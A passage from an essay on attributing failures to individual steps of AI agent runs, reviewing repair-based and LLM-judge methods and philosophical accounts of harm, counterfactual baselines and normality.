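The comparison favours CausalFlow in one respect. Its repair prompt includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly, while the published prompts for the rival methods don't include the answer. Without it, the success rate of CausalFlow's individual corrections fell from 63% to 41% on the hard search questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but didn't fall on the other two sets. The counts for the Python programs contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems listed.

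For most tasks, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would have succeeded. The program ran the corrected code only on the Python problems. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 60 of the model's predictions on the two search-based sets by hand. They could tell whether the prediction was right in 51 cases, and it was right in 45 of them.

A score that takes the best of three attempts has a further weakness if chance plays a part. Suppose the restart and the patch have failed, and an analyst "repairs" the patch by applying the same patch again. With new random events each time, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability

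1 − 0.40³ = 0.936

The patch would usually be blamed although it was the right step, because even replacing it with doing nothing would succeed at least once in three tries with probability 0.784. A fair test would also rerun the unchanged step three times and compare the results with those of the corrections, but none of the paper's ablation experiments includes this control.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that in most repaired runs only one or two steps score 1, and conclude that many failures are local. One of their own checks fits poorly with this. In 100 failed runs on school mathematics, with five proposed corrections per step, 615 steps (about six per run) had at least two corrections that worked. This is to be expected if a later step can make up for an earlier mistake. A successful repair shows that the agent could still have avoided failure at that step, but not that the step was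 where things went wrong. That distinction matters a great deal for assigning blame, though hardly at all to an engineer who only needs one working fix.

### Do step scores measure the effect of a step?

Many evaluators skip repairs and replays and ask a language model to read the log and name the decisive step. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what such judgements measure in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*. In 499 runs across 12 repositories, their agents read a bug report and searched the repository for the files that needed changing. The main outcome was the share of those files that the agent found.

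A step's contribution can be defined as the change in the expected outcome from just before the step to just after it. These contributions add up exactly to the actual outcome minus the outcome expected before the run began. Each one combines the effect of the agent's action with the effect of what the tool returned. He and colleagues separate the two effects because improving the agent's actions takes better planning and improving the tool's results takes better tools.

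Measuring the contributions was much harder than defining them. The researchers replayed runs eight times from each of 190 points in 38 tasks. Only 5.3% of the estimated step effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The variation among replays depended mainly on the task, and hardly at all on the position of the step or the type of tool.

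Eight replays can detect only large effects, so this result doesn't show that the steps had no effect. With eight runs of each plan, the estimated difference between restarting and waiting would have a standard error of 0.24, more than twice the true difference of 0.10. He and colleagues likewise present the result as a limit on what they could feasibly measure.

Their experiment with the judges gave a clearer result. They kept the judging model and its instructions the same and changed only whether the model could see what happened after the step it was scoring. When it could, the blame moved to a later step in 59 of 70 runs and stayed at the same step in 10. The average shift was about half the length of the run. Two other judging models showed a similar shift on a smaller set of runs.

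He and colleagues call this a bias because later actions partly result from the step being judged, so using them to judge it distorts the estimate of its effect. When given the full log, the judge chose a step that opened or revealed a correct file 90% of the time, though only 41% of all steps did so. The researchers conclude that such judges measure relevance to the answer, which may have little to do with how much a step changed the result.

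The shift shows that a judge's verdict depends heavily on what the judge can see, but it doesn't show that the earlier choice was right. The word "bias" also assumes that the question is how much a step changes the expected outcome given what came before. Someone asking why this run failed can reasonably use what happened later, as single-occasion credit does. But a judge that only reads the log hasn't worked out what would have followed a different step, so its verdict needs a separate check for either question.

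### Is there a comparison that holds for every purpose?

Philosophers have looked for a comparison that doesn't depend on the evaluator's purpose, especially in work on harm. On many accounts, harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so these accounts also have to specify what would otherwise have happened.

The counterfactual comparative account uses what would actually have happened without the event as its baseline. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) sets out a version in which an event harms someone if that person would be better off in the closest possible world (the one most like ours) where the event doesn't occur. The best argument for this account is that the facts of the case, including the agent's habits and character, determine the alternative, so nobody has to choose it.

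Those habits also create its hardest case. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) discusses an example from Alastair Norcross's *Morality by Degrees* (2020). A violent basketball coach chokes a woman who has annoyed him. He would have attacked her more brutally if he hadn't taken anger-management classes, so the account implies that choking her was a benefit. By the same logic, an agent that reinstalls whenever it doesn't restart earns +0.50 for restarting. A defender can reply that an act may leave someone better off than the alternative without earning the agent any praise. But Eggleston rejects this version because the more malevolent a person is, the more violent acts will count as benefits.

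He defends two other versions, which compare the act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. Norcross's main case against them involves a machine with 100 buttons. A victim will suffer agony unless a visitor presses one. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, each lower-numbered button reduces it more, and button 0 prevents it completely. The visitor presses 99. Both versions imply that this benefits the victim, but Norcross thinks that if any act harms, this one does.

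Eggleston answers with the reverse case. A man will enjoy extreme pleasure unless a visitor presses a button, and pressing 99 takes a little of it away. This seems to harm him even though he is left with great pleasure, and both of Eggleston's versions imply that it does. But a comparison with the best available option counts the visitors in both cases as harming someone, so the example supports Eggleston less than it first appears to. The drawback of that comparison is that no act could ever benefit anyone, just as no action has a positive advantage over the best policy.

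Norcross's reply, *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 but walks away on seeing the visitor at the controls. Pressing 99 counts as a benefit if the baseline is the visitor being present but inactive, because the victim would then have suffered the full agony. It counts as a harm if the baseline is the visitor's absence, since the bystander would have prevented all the pain. The bystander plays the same part as the technician who stays away when the agent is on duty.

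### Context, normality and defaults

Norcross, who has worked on this problem since *Harming In Context* (2005), holds that an act harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and that the context of the conversation helps determine which alternative that is. His most persuasive example is a will that leaves him half of his father's estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he was a bad son and deserved nothing. "The will harmed him" is true in a conversation about his plans for the money, while "the will benefited him" is true in one about how he treated his father.

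The view has odd consequences for reports of earlier conversations. Eggleston points out that a speaker could truthfully say that she was right to call an act harmful yesterday and that the act was not harmful. Norcross compares this with a politician who tells two audiences that a proposal is popular and may be right in front of only one of them, because "popular" means popular with the people present. He also expects real disagreements to be rare, since almost any conversation about poking someone in the eye will compare it with not doing so.

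Eggleston then adds eleven buttons to the machine, ten of which make the pain worse, and asks whether pressing 99 now becomes a benefit. A random baseline would give that result if there were enough worse buttons. Norcross replies that pressing 0 is just as easy as before, so people would still use it as the comparison in nearly every conversation.

Context limits which comparisons speakers can choose, because their listeners' expectations also matter, but people may expect different things. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, thinks the appropriate alternative is hard to specify, and prefers to treat moral judgements as contrasts between an act and particular alternatives. Norcross considers this close to his own position, since both regard comparisons as the basic moral facts. In the case of the buttons, the basic fact is the ranking of all the options.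 Once we know that pressing 99 was the second-worst option and that pressing 0 would have required no extra sacrifice, calling the act a harm or a benefit doesn't change how bad the choice was.

Normality offers a more structured way to choose a comparison. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock combine a causal model of what depends on what, which an experimenter could test by intervening, with a ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal. They grade a cause by the most normal world that shows the outcome depending on it. The best argument for this approach is that it explains why people usually name only one cause of an event when many factors were necessary.

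The ranking can also rule out causes. In an example from Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. The antidote would have made a difference if an assassin had poisoned the coffee, but that world is less normal than the actual one. The definition excludes that world, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause of the survival.

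"Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking covers both meanings and may rest on subjective judgements. The meanings conflict if a company's rules require staff to restore the backup but most of them reinstall. If a patch will follow, the restart scores +0.50 against reinstalling, the usual action, and −0.30 against restoring the backup, the required one. Pan and colleagues avoid the conflict by taking "normally" to mean the agent's usual policy, but then a bad habit becomes the standard. Halpern and Hitchcock can reply that their approach at least keeps the ranking separate from the causal facts, so people who agree on the probabilities can see that they disagree only about what is normal.

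Some formal definitions of harm require the user to choose a baseline and state it. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson calculate harm from a causal model, a measure of how good each outcome is, and a default action or policy. The definition's greatest strength is that anyone who uses the same inputs gets the same answer. The default can be something other than doing nothing. When a doctor chooses between two treatments, for instance, the natural default for judging one may be the other.

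The obvious objection to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm is that they don't offer a general method for choosing the default. They reply that statements about harm usually imply a default. They also show that using one default for every case, or counting an act as harmful if any alternative would have been better, leads to counterintuitive results.

*Counterfactual harm* specifies a default action, but *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) specifies a default level of well-being. Roughly, an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than an alternative and below this level. This separates harming people from merely failing to benefit them, which the counterfactual comparative account doesn't do. In the repair example, restarting and patching gives the owner a 0.60 chance of success, when restoring and patching would have given 0.90. The agent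 harmed the owner if a contract promised 0.80, but only failed to do better if the owner was entitled to expect 0.50.

Beckers and colleagues accept that in euthanasia, their hardest case, reasonable people disagree about the default and so about whether the doctor harms the patient. Their definition doesn't settle the disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement is about what the patient could expect, which two people can dispute even if they agree on every medical fact.

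### Can an evaluator choose the verdict?

If no baseline is neutral, a dishonest evaluator can easily pick one that gives the result they want. They can make the restart look good by comparing it with reinstalling, or bad by comparing it with restoring. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the bias, because both scores are correct.

One reply is to fix the baseline in advance, according to the purpose, so that an evaluator can't try several and publish the most convenient. But a purpose rarely determines every detail. An evaluator deciding whether to keep the agent must still judge whether the technician would have come, and the answer changes the score from +0.50 to −0.30. That is at least a factual question, which the manager can investigate.

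Fixing a measure in advance doesn't guarantee that it is informative. He et al. had committed beforehand to comparing the judge's choice of step with the choice based on replays. The two differed in 97.1% of cases, but this is weak evidence against the judge, because a random choice among the steps of a typical run would also miss any given step about 95% of the time, and the replay results were too noisy to serve as a standard. He et al. withdrew the criterion and explained why. An evaluator who registers a baseline should therefore also work out what score to expect from chance alone.

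Another reply is to report several baselines. Readers can then find the comparison they care about, and a claim that holds for every baseline is hard to dismiss. But the evaluator still chooses the baselines, as with the range test, and can leave out inconvenient ones. If there are only a few options, the evaluator can solve this problem by publishing the outcome of each, so that readers can calculate any score themselves. This isn't feasible for a language model that could have written any of a million messages.

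Reporting rankings instead of signs comes closest to neutral, and it fits Norcross's view that the ranking of options is the basic fact. Within one situation, the evaluator's choice of alternative can't change the ranking, but their choice of continuation still could. Reporting the gaps between scores is better than reporting the order alone, since a ranking doesn't show whether the best action leads by 0.20 or by 0.002.

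An evaluator can't use a ranking to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to keep the agent. When a real decision is pending, the evaluator has little freedom in choosing the alternative, because it is whatever will happen if the answer is no. If the company would call the technician instead, the technician's plan is the right comparison, regardless of how the evaluator wants the agent to look. The evaluator has much more freedom when assigning praise or blame for a past action if no decision depends on the verdict. The objection then succeeds against a bare claim that the restart helped, but it is much weaker against the claim that the restart did better than reinstalling would have done, followed by the same patch.
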